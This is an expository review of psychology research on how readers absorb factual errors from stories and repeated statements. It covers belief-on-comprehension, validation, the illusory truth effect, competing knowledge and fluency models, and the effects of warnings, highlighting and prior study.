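Readers also build on the errors. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, wrote stories in which a reader could combine two references to reach a conclusion that the text never stated. A story on this plan might call the Atlantic the largest ocean and mention, some pages later, that the deepest trench in the world lies in the largest ocean. Anyone who puts the two together will place the trench in the Atlantic. (It is in the Pacific.)

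The later general-knowledge test asked about such conclusions. Participants had drawn and remembered both true and false ones, and it made no difference whether the two references were next to each other or many sentences apart.

An answer inferred from a false statement is better evidence of belief than a repeated name. The story did not state where the trench was, so a reader who answers "the Atlantic" must have used the false statement as a premise. She may have done so only to follow the story, without accepting the premise as fact, but she still gave the conclusion as an answer about the world.

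The inference also creates an error that is harder to trace. A reader who is later reminded that the Pacific is the largest ocean can recognize the story's mistake, but she may still place the trench in the Atlantic because she never read that claim anywhere.

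## Whether readers check claims against what they know as they read

A reader who sees a story call the Atlantic the largest ocean may later place the world's deepest trench there. She may have accepted the claim as soon as she understood it, or she may have sensed that it conflicted with what she knew about the Pacific and used it later anyway. Psychologists have evidence for both possibilities, but the experiments supporting each mostly used different kinds of statements.

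### Accepting a claim in order to understand it

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people cannot understand a claim without believing it, at least briefly. He took the idea from the philosopher Spinoza, who held that people accept a claim as they understand it and need a further, effortful step to reject it. On this view, anything that disrupts that step leaves them believing the claim. Descartes, by contrast, held that people can understand a claim while withholding judgment and decide later whether it is true.

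The two views predict different mistakes after an interruption. If people begin by withholding judgment, an interruption should leave them as unsure of true claims as of false ones. If they begin by believing, it should make them mistake false claims for true ones but not the reverse. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this with invented facts, such as the meanings of words in a nonexistent language. The word "true" or "false" appeared after each statement, and on some trials a tone interrupted participants, who had to press a key. Interruptions made participants more likely to remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false.

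Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, had participants play a judge and read two crime reports, with the true statements in black and the false ones in red. The false statements made the crime worse in one report, for example by giving the robber a gun, as Marsh and Yang describe, and milder in the other. Half the participants also had to search a stream of digits for the number 5 as they read. These distracted readers recommended an average of 5.83 years in prison when the false statements made the crime milder and nearly twice as long when they made it worse. Readers who did not have to search recommended averages of 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively.

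Participants in these experiments knew nothing about the robber beyond the report, so they had only the red print to identify false statements. This allows an explanation that doesn't involve belief. Suppose people store every statement and mark the false ones. Anyone who forgets a mark will remember a false statement as true, but forgetting can't turn a true statement into a false one. An interruption that keeps people from storing the mark would therefore produce the same lopsided mistakes, even if they never believed the statement while reading it. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, note that this pattern fits a theory of negation that works in much this way.

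Later replications of the crime-report experiment also count against Gilbert's explanation. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) had 74 students in Brussels listen to reports in which one speaker gave the true statements and another the false ones. Half the students were distracted by having to count every form of the French verb for "to have" as they listened. A second experiment, with 43 students, followed the original more closely and used green and red print. In both experiments, participants judged the criminal more harshly when false statements made his crime sound worse, and distraction did not reliably increase this influence. The second experiment was small enough that it could have missed a moderate effect of distraction, but in the first, if anything, the false statements influenced undistracted listeners slightly more than distracted ones.

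On Gilbert's account, people who could give the reports their full attention should have been able to reject the false statements. Pantazi and colleagues suggest that the error arises later, when people remember a statement but not its label. Participants who misremembered more false statements as true also tended to be more influenced by them in their judgments. In another experiment, the researchers showed the statements one at a time with a label under each, and the overall tendency to remember false statements as true disappeared. Counting verbs during a report didn't make people more credulous, though it should have if, as Gilbert could reply, following a continuous report uses up the attention that rejection needs.

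### False statements that slow an unrelated answer

Richter and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tone, but used statements about the real world. Their 36 participants had firm knowledge about some of the statements ("Soft soap is edible") and little about others ("Toothpaste contains sulfur"). For false statements about unfamiliar matters, the interruption lowered the share of correct answers on the later test from 55% to 45%. For false statements that contradicted firm knowledge, it fell only from 83% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. (The researchers counted late answers as wrong, so 45% doesn't mean that people did worse than guessing.)

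The researchers concluded that understanding a text includes checking it against any relevant knowledge the reader has, a process called validation. But participants in this experiment knew that they would have to remember which statements were true. To find out whether people validate statements when nobody asks them to, Richter and colleagues adapted the Stroop task. In the original version, people name the color of a word's ink. They are slow to say "green" when the word "red" is printed in green, because they can't help reading it.

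In the adapted task, three-word statements appeared on a screen one word at a time. At a signal, participants had to say whether the current word was spelled correctly. The statement's truth didn't affect the correct answer. If readers still registered that a statement was false, they should feel some pull toward "no", which should slow them down when the correct answer was "yes".

| Presentation and required answer | After a true statement | After a false statement |
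|---|---:|---:|
| 750 ms per word, "yes" | 744 ms | 893 ms |
| 750 ms per word, "no" | 682 ms | 729 ms |
| 300 or 600 ms per word, "yes" | 697 ms | 912 ms |
| 300 or 600 ms per word, "no" | 758 ms | 790 ms |

False statements slowed both answers, but they slowed "yes" more than "no". At the slowest presentation rate, they delayed "yes" by 149 milliseconds and "no" by less than 50. At the faster rates, they delayed "yes" by 215 milliseconds and "no" by 32, and people were also slower to answer "no" than "yes" after a true statement. The unexpected last words of false statements may have contributed to the delays, but surprise alone should slow both answers about equally. The researchers checked that the words in the true and false statements were associated about as closely in ordinary language, so differences in word association probably don't explain the result.

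Studies of more ordinary reading have found similar signs that readers check claims against what they know. In an experiment by Singer (1993), people read that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and that the fire grew hotter. They were then quicker to answer whether water extinguishes fire than people who had read a control version. The odd outcome had apparently brought the relevant fact to mind. Abendroth and Richter describe a study by van Moort and colleagues in which sentences that contradicted historical facts disrupted reading more, and for longer, than sentences that contradicted an earlier part of the same text.

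Richter and colleagues argue that Gilbert's model applies when readers know little that bears on a claim, as when laypeople read medical information, and they do not claim to have refuted it. Their response times also cannot rule out a very brief initial belief. In the experiment with the slowest presentation, the signal came 400 milliseconds after the last word appeared. By then, a reader might already have accepted and then rejected the statement.

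One likely reason validation fails to protect people who read that Franklin invented the light bulb is that this error is much less obvious than the ones Richter used. In a pretest, people judged Richter's familiar false statements, such as "Soft soap is edible," false 98% of the time and were very sure of their answers. Franklin, however, is close enough to Edison to pass as a partial match. Another of Richter's experiments shows how much this difference could matter. Participants studied familiar statements without any labels and later judged whether they were true. They correctly rejected about 79% of the false statements they had studied but only 65% of new ones. Unlike planted errors in stories, these falsehoods did not mislead people on the later test. The new false statements may have been harder to understand in the short time allowed, so the gap doesn't prove that seeing a falsehood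 helps people reject it.

### When beliefs interfere with the check

Readers check text against their opinions as well as against facts. Abendroth and Richter studied what happens when text conflicts with a reader's opinions, using claims about issues such as biofuels, climate change and vegan diets for children. Participants first said which side of each issue they favored. They then read claims word by word and, at a signal, pressed "yes" if the word on the screen was blue and "no" if it was black.

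In an experiment with 84 people, "yes" answers took an average of 523 milliseconds after false claims and 473 after true ones. This delay was longer when claims went against the reader's opinion (about 63 milliseconds) than when they agreed with it (about 8 milliseconds, which could easily be chance). A larger experiment with 226 people found the same pattern, with estimated delays of about 74 and 25 milliseconds, so false claims that agree with a reader's opinion may still slow the reader a little. In both experiments, the effect of the reader's opinion on the delay was only just statistically significant.

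People in the larger experiment were also asked directly whether each claim was true. They accepted 47% of the false claims that agreed with their opinions and 31% of those that didn't. For true claims, the figures were 80% and 62%. The gap between true and false claims was about the same whether or not the claims agreed with people's opinions. So when people judged the claims deliberately, their opinions made them readier to say "true" but hardly affected how well they told true from false. The response times, in contrast, suggest that the check becomes weaker when people like what they read.

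It is less clear that these readers neglected facts they knew. Before the reading tasks, they answered an average of 30 of 40 knowledge questions correctly. With three options per question, about 5 of those answers could have been lucky guesses. The analysis adjusted for whether a person had answered the relevant question correctly, rather than looking only at claims whose facts that person knew. Some questions also covered only part of what a reader needed to know to reject a claim. One false claim was that a vegan diet is healthy for children because the calcium in animal products harms them. The matching question asked what children need calcium for. A person can know that calcium builds bones and still wonder whether the calcium in milk has some drawback.

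### New memories competing with old knowledge

The psychologist David Rapp, who led the experiments with fantasy stories, attributes readers' use of false statements to ordinary memory processes. In his account, what people have just read competes with what they already knew, both as they read and when they later answer questions.

The competition during reading depends on which memories become active. In a model by O'Brien and Cook, which Abendroth and Richter use, the words on the page automatically reactivate memories that overlap with them enough. The reader connects the new text with these memories and checks whether the two are consistent. A sentence about Franklin and the light bulb may activate his kite, his experiments with electricity and the general idea of an inventor. If "Edison" is only weakly activated, the reader has little to check the name on the page against. Whether or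 not she objects, she may form an episodic trace, a memory of reading that statement on that occasion.

A test question can then activate both memories. The student may have known about Edison for years without thinking of him lately, but she read the sentence about Franklin recently, and it resembles the question. She gives whichever name comes to mind more easily, perhaps taking that ease as a sign that the name is right.

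This account explains why studying the correct answers just before the stories protected readers, but it less easily explains why retrieving them did not. Its supporters could say that retrieval also strengthened the memory of the false statement, but if they can assume that either memory was strengthened as needed, the account will fit almost any result. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure how strong each memory was before seeing which answer people gave.

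### Between a moment's disturbance and a correct answer

A reader can register a mismatch between a claim and what she knows and still adopt the error. To avoid this, the false word has to disturb her reading enough that she becomes aware of what is wrong. When someone later asks her the question, she also has to remember that the statement was false or recall the right answer.

Some of the clearest evidence that an error can disrupt reading without being noticed comes from eye movements. In one experiment, researchers tracked people's eyes as they read true-or-false statements containing errors like the one about Moses. Errors disrupted reading immediately only when readers detected them and the wrong word was far in meaning from the right one. But all the errors disrupted reading later, including the ones readers missed. Beucler and colleagues' finding that people who missed a Moses error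 were less confident, even when they had little time to think, also suggests that readers respond to errors they don't notice. But half-known facts could explain some of that doubt, so the eye movements are better evidence of a response to the error itself.

People can also consciously reject a claim and still be influenced by it, like the readers who repeated errors they had acknowledged in a story. Pantazi and colleagues describe a study by Fiedler and colleagues (1996) in which participants said, when asked, that a certain person was not aggressive, but later tended to rate that person as more aggressive. Marsh and Yang report that eyewitnesses generally reject misleading information from a source they distrust, such as a child, if they are tested immediately, but become more likely to accept it after a delay. They evidently knew at first to discount the information, but lost or stopped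 using that knowledge sooner than the information itself.

The Stroop experiments don't separate these steps. They show a disturbance within about a second of reading, but they did not test whether people who slowed down at a false statement later accepted it. The story experiments with pretests recorded readers' later answers but not how they responded to each error while reading. Research on brain damage is even less direct. Marsh and Yang cite a study in which patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex were more credulous in general. This fits Gilbert's idea of a separate rejection step, but the damage could equally have weakened patients' ability to compare claims with what they know.

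Pantazi and colleagues proposed measuring people's immediate response to false statements and their later beliefs in the same experiment. This would show whether someone can reject a statement at first and come to believe it afterward. To study knowledge neglect, researchers would also need to test beforehand whether each reader knew about Edison. Readers who slow down at "Franklin" might be more likely to answer "Edison" later, because the mismatch brought the right name to mind, or more likely to answer "Franklin", because the extra time helped them remember that name.

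## Repeated false statements and the dispute over knowledge and fluency

In the story experiments, readers had to come up with a name. If the student instead reads "Franklin invented the light bulb" a second time and only has to say whether it is true, she can go by how easy the sentence feels to read, without recalling any other inventor. People tend to judge repeated statements truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated it in 1977. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* describes how they asked people to rate the truth of trivia statements in several sessions, repeating some of the statements across sessions. People rated the repeated statements higher than new ones, whether or not they were true.

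The most common explanation is that repetition makes a statement more fluent, or easier to process. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, note that ease and truth often go together in the real world, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. The effect seems to depend on contrast, since according to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* it appears reliably only when people judge fluent and less fluent statements together.

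### How large the effect is

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated an average effect of g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Here, g is the difference between ratings of repeated and new statements, measured in standard deviations. At 0.37, a repeated statement with an average rating would score higher than roughly 64% of new statements, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

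That figure includes a correction for publication bias, because the researchers found signs that unfavorable results were missing. Many small studies had results just large enough to be statistically significant, while few comparable studies fell just short. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies on the effect reported significant results. The correction estimates the result of a perfectly precise study from how results vary with imprecision across the studies. It is less accurate when studies differ a lot, as these did.

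The researchers also had to fill in missing standard deviations for 136 of the 366 results they combined, and the corrected estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the method they used. They rated only 43 of the studies as having a low risk of bias, mostly because the others had not registered their plans in advance, but the results of those 43 did not reliably differ from the rest. Repetition almost certainly makes statements seem truer, though the average effect is modest.

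The effect of repetition also varies with the material, averaging 0.41 for ordinary statements and 0.17 for news headlines. It was at least as large for paraphrased statements as for those repeated word for word, which suggests that people respond to familiar meaning and not only to familiar wording. The effect was much weaker when people had judged, on first reading, whether the statements were true, an approach that Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh tested in four experiments.

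But Ye and colleagues did not compare facts people knew with facts they didn't. Experimenters have usually chosen statements whose truth participants are unlikely to know, such as the true statement "Starfish have no brains." They mostly assumed that repetition could sway people about starfish but could never persuade them that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. The average of 0.37 is therefore little evidence for or against knowledge neglect.

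### Falsehoods that people knew to be false

In 2015, *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* reported two experiments that tested this assumption. Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh used true and false statements about well-known and obscure facts. One of the obscure falsehoods was that Billy the Kid's last name was Garrett, the name of the sheriff who shot him.

In the first experiment, participants rated how true the statements were and later took a multiple-choice test on the same facts. They rated repeated falsehoods as truer than new ones even when they later chose the right answer on the test. A test given after the ratings can misjudge what people knew beforehand, so Fazio measured knowledge before the session in *Repetition increases perceived truth even for known falsehoods* (2020). She again found that repetition raised truth ratings for falsehoods that contradicted what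 participants knew.

The second experiment replaced the ratings with a choice between "true" and "false". Participants judged 176 statements, 22 for each combination of true or false, well known or obscure, and already seen or new. The researchers wanted to work out from the pattern of answers how knowledge and fluency combine.

More recent experiments of the same kind show how far answers shift. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, tested 618 German adults online. Participants rated how interesting 36 trivia statements were, did an unrelated puzzle, and then judged those statements and 36 new ones. The experimenters told some participants that most of the statements were true and told others that most were false. The table gives simple averages across the six groups in the three experiments.

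| Type of statement | Called true when new | Called true when repeated | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Well known, false | 21% | 31% | 9.5 |
| Well known, true | 77% | 81% | 4.4 |
| Obscure, false | 41% | 51% | 9.4 |
| Obscure, true | 53% | 61% | 8.5 |

Repetition increased acceptance of false statements as much when they contradicted well-known facts as when they contradicted obscure ones. People still rejected 69% of the repeated statements that contradicted well-known facts. Repetition changed about one judgment in ten, so most people who knew the fact probably went on rejecting the false statement.

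Schmidt and Heck chose these statements as well known because people in an earlier study had judged them correctly 89% of the time. Their own participants judged only about 78% of the new ones correctly. With two possible answers, that suggests they knew slightly more than half of these facts and guessed at the rest. Some of the increase therefore comes from people who never knew the fact, so the 2015 test of each participant's own knowledge still matters.

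Equal increases in percentage points may not reflect equal influence either. According to the University of Marburg's *New preprint on the link between plausibility of statements* (2024), Aktepe and Heck found that repetition may have the same effect on plausible and implausible statements when measured on a hidden scale, even though their acceptance rates change by different amounts. On such a scale, an effect that raises acceptance from 50% to 60% would raise it from 5% to only about 8%, a change that an experiment could easily miss. This may be why Ye and colleagues describe the effect as unreliable for extremely implausible statements, while Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite studies that found it for highly implausible ones.

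### Two models of a truth judgment

Researchers in 2015 compared two models of how people judge whether a statement is true. Both use three probabilities. K is the chance of retrieving the relevant fact from memory, F is the chance of relying on fluency, and G is the chance of guessing "true". Someone who retrieves the fact answers correctly, and someone who relies on fluency always answers "true".

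In the knowledge-first model, people rely on fluency only if they fail to retrieve the fact, and they guess only if they do neither. The chance of calling a false statement true is:

(1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

In the fluency-first model, people who rely on fluency answer "true" no matter what they know. They use their knowledge only when they don't rely on fluency, and the chance becomes:

F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

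Suppose people have an 80% chance of retrieving a fact (K = 0.8) and guess "true" half the time (G = 0.5). Suppose also that repetition increases their reliance on fluency from F = 0.1 to F = 0.3.

| Statements called true | New | Repeated |
|---|---:|---:|
| False statements, knowledge first | 11% | 13% |
| False statements, fluency first | 19% | 37% |
| True statements, either model | 91% | 93% |

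If people consult their knowledge first, repetition can influence only the 20% of cases in which retrieval fails, so acceptance of the falsehood rises by 2 percentage points. If they rely on fluency first, repetition also leads them to rely on it in cases where they would otherwise have used their knowledge, and acceptance rises by 18 points.

The two models give the same results for true statements. In both, a person calls a true statement false only if she doesn't retrieve the fact, doesn't rely on fluency, and then guesses "false". The order of these steps doesn't change the chance that all three happen, so only responses to false statements can distinguish the models.

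The models also predict different effects on accuracy. In the knowledge-first model, repetition raises the rate of "true" answers equally for true and false statements. The gap between the two rates stays at 80 points, so people remain just as able to tell true statements from false ones. In the fluency-first model, the gap shrinks from 72 points to 56 because people use their knowledge less often.

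The fluency-first model fit the answers in the second 2015 experiment well, but the knowledge-first model did not. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* later reanalyzed the answers of 39 participants with a method that allows for differences between people, and found the data at least 10⁴² times more probable under the fluency-first model. This ratio compares only these two models, and the knowledge-first model could have fit poorly because it contained a bad assumption, even if its central idea was right.

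### What was wrong with the knowledge-first model

Schmidt and Heck identified two problems. One is that the data can't determine how much people rely on fluency in the original knowledge-first model. Someone who doesn't retrieve the fact can answer "true" because of fluency or by guessing, and the data give only the combined rate. For example, the values above imply that people who don't retrieve the fact say "true" to 55% of new statements and 65% of repeated ones. But the same percentages result if people never rely on fluency for new statements, do so for 22% of repeated ones, and otherwise guess "true" 55% of the time. Schmidt and Heck solved this by setting F to zero for new statements, so that F measures only what repetition adds. This makes the estimates meaningful but doesn't improve the model's poor fit, because the predicted answers stay the same.

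The other problem, which does affect the fit, is that both original models assume people are equally able to use their knowledge on true and false statements. Some falsehoods are harder to reject than others. Schmidt and Heck point out that almost anyone can see that the Mediterranean is not the largest ocean, while more people would mistakenly believe that the Atlantic is.

The knowledge-first model fit the 2015 data well when it was given separate values of K for true and false statements. People appeared to use their knowledge on 68% of well-known true statements but only 26% of well-known false ones. The estimate for false statements is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 5% to 48%.

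With this repair, the knowledge-first model can produce the pattern that had seemed possible only if fluency came first. If people fail to retrieve the fact for 32% of true statements and 74% of false ones, repetition can increase "true" answers for more than twice the share of false statements as true ones. Repetition then lowers accuracy even though nobody ignores a fact they have retrieved.

Since the fluency-first model also fit the 2015 answers well, those answers can't show which of the two models is right. Schmidt and Heck call the evidence from their reanalysis preliminary.

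### New experiments with mixed results

A good fit to old data is weak support for a repaired model, because almost any model fits better with more adjustable numbers. With separate values of K, the knowledge-first model has six to explain eight percentages. Schmidt and Heck therefore collected data that would be harder to fit.

This is why they told participants what share of the statements was true. Someone who expects 70% to be true should guess "true" more often than someone who expects 30%, but should know no more about oceans. Changing the expected share should therefore change only guessing, which makes it easier to separate guessing from knowledge. The second experiment added feedback and a bonus of up to half the participation fee for correct answers. In the third, the bonus could reach 150% of the fee, and participants heard that 25% or 75% of the statements were true.

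The researchers scored each model on how well it fit the answers, with a penalty for flexibility. They first pooled everyone's answers, then used a method that allows for differences between individuals. Lower scores are better, and only scores from the same experiment and analysis can be compared.

| Experiment | Repaired knowledge-first, pooled | Fluency-first, pooled | Repaired knowledge-first, individual | Fluency-first, individual |
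|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No bonus, 170 people | 23.9 | 21.2 | 4,515.6 | 4,591.8 |
| Small bonus, 208 people | 34.9 | 26.8 | 5,505.5 | 5,515.8 |
| Large bonus, 240 people | 32.8 | 23.2 | 6,462.6 | 6,434.8 |

The pooled analysis favored the fluency-first model in all three experiments, though only slightly in the one without a bonus. The individual analysis favored the repaired knowledge-first model in the first two experiments and the fluency-first model in the third. Pooling can mislead when people differ, so the individual analysis deserves at least as much weight. Schmidt and Heck cautiously side with the fluency-first model but say they can't reject the repaired knowledge-first model.

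The comparison was also somewhat uneven because the fluency-first model had to use the same value of K for true and false statements. Its equations can't distinguish unequal knowledge from a greater reliance on fluency. Neither tested model covers the possibility that falsehoods are harder to reject and people also sometimes let fluency override what they know.

The averages in the earlier table suggest the same conclusion. With Schmidt and Heck's estimates, the repaired knowledge-first model predicts that repetition will raise acceptance of well-known falsehoods a little over half as much as acceptance of obscure ones. The fluency-first model predicts an increase about 40% larger for well-known falsehoods than for obscure ones. The observed increases were equal, which falls between the two predictions.

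F also may not measure fluency. In the third experiment, the fluency-first model's estimate of F for repeated statements was 0.08 among people who expected few true statements and 0.26 among those who expected many. But a sentence should be equally easy to read in both groups. Perhaps people noticed that a statement was familiar and then decided how much to trust that feeling, which would make their answers less automatic than the word "fluency" suggests. F could also reflect recognition of the statement, or how well its parts fit together in memory. Ye and colleagues describe a theory based on the latter, in which repetition strengthens links between the ideas in a statement.

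Experiments with time limits don't support the simple idea that fluency acts quickly and knowledge slowly either. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021), in *Judging fast and slow*, expected time pressure to increase the effect of repetition by making people rely more on fluency and retrieve less knowledge. In three experiments, it did not. This doesn't rule out the fluency-first model, because its equations describe which influence determines the answer, not which one acts first. But it removes one reason to think that people call a known falsehood true because they answer before retrieving what they know.

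### Overruled knowledge or failed retrieval

If the repaired knowledge-first model is right, knowledge neglect looks more like a failure to retrieve knowledge than a choice to override it. The student never thinks of Edison, so she judges the sentence about Franklin by how familiar it feels.

It makes sense that this would happen more often with false statements. "The Pacific is the largest ocean" contains the right answer, so a reader only has to recognize it. To reject "The Atlantic is the largest ocean", she has to recall the Pacific herself or sense that something is wrong with the Atlantic. The Moses experiments showed how easily people accept a word that is close enough to the right one. A multiple-choice test is also easier, because "Pacific" is among the options. A participant can recognize the right answer there even if she couldn't have retrieved it while judging the statement.

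Failed retrieval still counts as knowledge neglect, because the fact is in memory, but the likely remedy is different. Schmidt and Heck suggest that better background knowledge or rewards for accuracy should help if people use knowledge first, while warnings may work better if they use fluency first. But better background knowledge would help only to the extent that people retrieve it at the right moment. Rewards have a similar limit, since wanting to be right doesn't necessarily help people remember the relevant fact. In the experiment with the largest bonus, participants who expected mostly true statements accepted 29% of well-known falsehoods when they were new and 44% when they were repeated.

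An experiment could test the two explanations more directly by showing people the right answer just before they judge each false statement. If repetition still made "The Atlantic is the largest ocean" seem truer to someone who had just read "Pacific", failed retrieval would be an unlikely explanation. If the effect disappeared, that would support failed retrieval, though the reminder might also have made people more suspicious of every statement. To check for this, the experimenters would also need to give reminders before true statements and see whether people began to reject those too.

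## Warnings, slower reading and marked errors

In the first of the three experiments in *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio warned students that the stories contained errors. Dreyer notes that they varied when the warning came. The warnings did not reduce the students' reliance on the stories. They should have helped if readers who know about Edison accept "Franklin" only because they have no reason to look for mistakes.

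Students who read easier stories were no less suggestible. In their second experiment, Marsh and Fazio warned everyone and gave them stories at either a sixth-grade or a twelfth-grade reading level (ages of about 11 and 17 in American schools). If the students had been too busy following the plot to check what they read, easier sentences should have left them more attention for checking.

This counts against the idea that readers would check if they had attention to spare, though it doesn't rule it out. Twelfth-grade prose may not have demanded much attention from these students, so simplifying it may have freed little. Simpler prose could also make a false remark seem truer because it is easier to read, which could cancel out a small gain from better checking.

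Marsh and Fazio conclude that readers do not spontaneously monitor fiction for truth. Richter's readers reacted to false statements without being prompted, but those statements were blatantly false. A warning at the start apparently does little to help readers catch errors as plausible as "Franklin".

### Rejecting errors or answering less

A warning may reduce the number of errors people repeat just by making them answer fewer questions, without making them better at telling true from false. The invented figures below compare unwarned readers with two groups of warned readers. One group, the selective readers, rejects many of the planted errors and still learns from the true sentences. The other, the cautious readers, withholds a third of the answers they would otherwise have given, whatever the story contained.

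| Answers on the final test | No warning | Selective readers | Cautious readers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted error, after the misleading version | 30% | 12% | 20% |
| Planted error, after the neutral version | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Correct answer, after the accurate version | 51% | 51% | 34% |
| Correct answer, after the neutral version | 30% | 30% | 20% |

Suggestibility is 24 percentage points without a warning, and falls to 6 for the selective readers and 16 for the cautious ones. The benefit of reading a true sentence stays at 21 points for the selective readers but drops to 14 for the cautious ones. An experimenter who tested only planted errors might conclude that both warnings worked, and miss that the cautious readers also learn less from true sentences.

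The warnings in Marsh and Fazio's first experiment did not lower suggestibility, so they produced neither pattern. Other attempts to make readers wary have had more effect, though not always a useful one. For example, discrediting the narrator in Houts's stories reduced what readers learned from true sentences but did not reliably protect them against false ones.

The forgetful narrator described earlier, from Houghton, Poirier and Klin's *Credible narrators and misinformed readers* (2022), had a more selective effect. Across three experiments, they found that a narrator's credibility affected how much misinformation readers took from him but not their memory for accurate information. In the first experiment, participants left about 44% of the relevant questions blank after an unreliable narrator and 40% after a reliable one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so reluctance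 to answer probably explains little of the drop in errors.

### A judgment after every sentence

In Marsh and Fazio's third experiment, readers pressed a key each time they detected an error. This lowered suggestibility without eliminating it. The researchers concluded that people can monitor a story if they are reminded throughout. Instructions to edit a story have a similar effect.

Even these readers missed most of the errors. Fazio reports in The Conversation that people who checked stories for errors sentence by sentence caught about 30% of them, although they knew enough to catch at least 70%.

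By a rough calculation, nearly all the remaining wrong answers come from errors that readers never noticed. Suppose readers who aren't checking would repeat 36 of 100 planted errors, about the rate in Houghton's first experiment, and readers who check catch 30 of the 100. At the 5% rate that Dreyer gives for errors readers had acknowledged, those who check later repeat one or two of the 30. If they repeat the other 70 at the usual rate, that adds about 25, so checking lowers the total from 36 to about 27.

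The calculation assumes that, without checking, readers would have repeated the caught errors as often as the missed ones. The caught errors may have been the least plausible, in which case checking prevented fewer wrong answers than calculated. A catch rate also means little unless readers flag true sentences much less often than false ones, which is why Kamas and colleagues counted false alarms in their experiments on the Moses question.

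Judging each sentence may work better than a warning because readers can't put the judgment off. Houghton and colleagues describe a study by Sparks and Rapp (2011) that is consistent with this. Participants learned in a preface whether an informant was trustworthy, then read his description of another character. In three of four experiments, they drew the same conclusions about the character either way, even when the researchers encouraged them to consider the informant's credibility. His credibility affected their conclusions only when they also had to evaluate the characters explicitly.

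### Slower recordings and red letters

Readers might also miss errors because they reach the next sentence before they have finished thinking about the last one. In other kinds of experiments, slowing the presentation had often reduced false memories, apparently by giving people time to monitor what they were taking in. In 2008, Fazio and Marsh tried this by slowing down audio recordings of stories, as Fazio explains in The Conversation. Participants who heard the slower versions gave more of the planted errors on the later test.

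Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, instead printed in red some of the phrases that needed checking. Readers no longer had to pick these claims out of the plot, only decide whether each was correct. But highlighting an error made readers more likely to give it as an answer later, even when it contradicted a fact so well known that many of them should have been able to recognize the error.

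As with the missing-letters task, the likely reason is that attention strengthens the memory of a statement whether or not the reader recognizes that it is false. Leaving aside the errors a reader would have made anyway, the chance that she repeats one from the story is roughly:

chance of repeating the error = (1 − chance of rejecting it) × chance of remembering it if not rejected

Suppose a reader rejects 10% of the errors and remembers 40% of the rest. She will repeat 0.90 × 0.40, or 36%, of the errors. If red print raises those figures to 15% and 50%, she will repeat 0.85 × 0.50, or 42.5%. She rejects more errors but also repeats more. With her memory at 50%, she would have to reject 28% of the errors to bring the share she repeats back down to 36%.

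Eslick and colleagues conclude that people are suggestible because they fail to monitor for errors, not because they can't find the claims that need checking. The increase in repeated errors shows that pointing readers to the right phrase is not enough to prevent them. Readers may still have checked slightly better, since a larger improvement in memory could have hidden a small improvement in checking.

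How readers use the extra attention also matters. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Hawkins and Hoch in which people rated either how easy advertising statements were to understand or how truthful they were. Repetition later had a stronger effect on the people who had rated ease. Readers who must decide whether each sentence contains an error are in a similar position to those who rated truthfulness. Readers told to pay special attention to red phrases can do so by reading them carefully, without ever asking whether they are true.

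Red print in these stories meant that a phrase should be checked, not that it was false. A reader used to textbooks that print key terms in color might even think the phrase was worth learning.

### Studying the right answer and recalling it

Strengthening people's knowledge of the right answer before they read the story might avoid drawing attention to the error. In *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, Mullet, Umanath and Marsh found that studying the answers just beforehand protected readers, but retrieving them from memory did not.

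Part of the explanation may be that studying gives everyone the right answer, while a retrieval test helps much less if someone can't produce it. Some participants who saw "Edison" on the study list may not have known the answer or may have been unsure of it. Study may therefore have protected people partly by teaching them facts, which would make the experiment weaker evidence that reminders help people use facts they already know.

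Retrieval may also make people notice the error more. Someone who has just answered "Who invented the light bulb?" is likely to pay attention when a story mentions who invented it, much as she would if the name were in red. Research on eyewitnesses supports this comparison. Chan and colleagues (2009) expected a test to protect witnesses against misleading information by strengthening their memory of the event, but the witnesses who took one became less accurate. In *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, a test misled people about as much as emphasizing the details in a misleading synopsis did. The researchers suggest that both made those details easier to remember.

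The two kinds of preparation may also differ in authority. A participant who has read "Edison" on a list of correct answers knows the experimenter considers it correct. One who has produced the name herself has no such confirmation and could take the story as correcting her. This would happen mainly with answers she wasn't sure of.

Everyone in the two retrieval experiments retrieved the answers, either minutes or a week beforehand, so the results show only that recent retrieval protected people no better than earlier retrieval. Retrieval may have made both groups attend more closely to the errors, but measuring that effect would require a group that had done no retrieval.

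Researchers could test these explanations by giving people the right answer immediately after each attempt to retrieve it. If that protected them as well as studying did, retrieval alone probably failed because it didn't provide the answer. If they still repeated as many errors as people given no answers, the questions were probably drawing their attention to the errors in the story.

### Why warnings help eyewitnesses

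Warnings can help people protect their memory of an event. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, describe a study by Greene and colleagues (1982) in which participants witnessed an event and later read an account of it that contained misleading details. Participants warned immediately before reading the account were more accurate about what they had seen than those who were not. They also read the account more slowly, and Greene and colleagues argued that they used the extra time to scrutinize it.

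One difference is that these witnesses knew what to compare the account with. It described a single event they had recently seen, so a warned witness could check each detail against her memory of it. A reader warned that a story contains errors might have to check any sentence against anything she knows about oceans, inventors or planets, and most of the sentences are about invented characters she knows nothing about.

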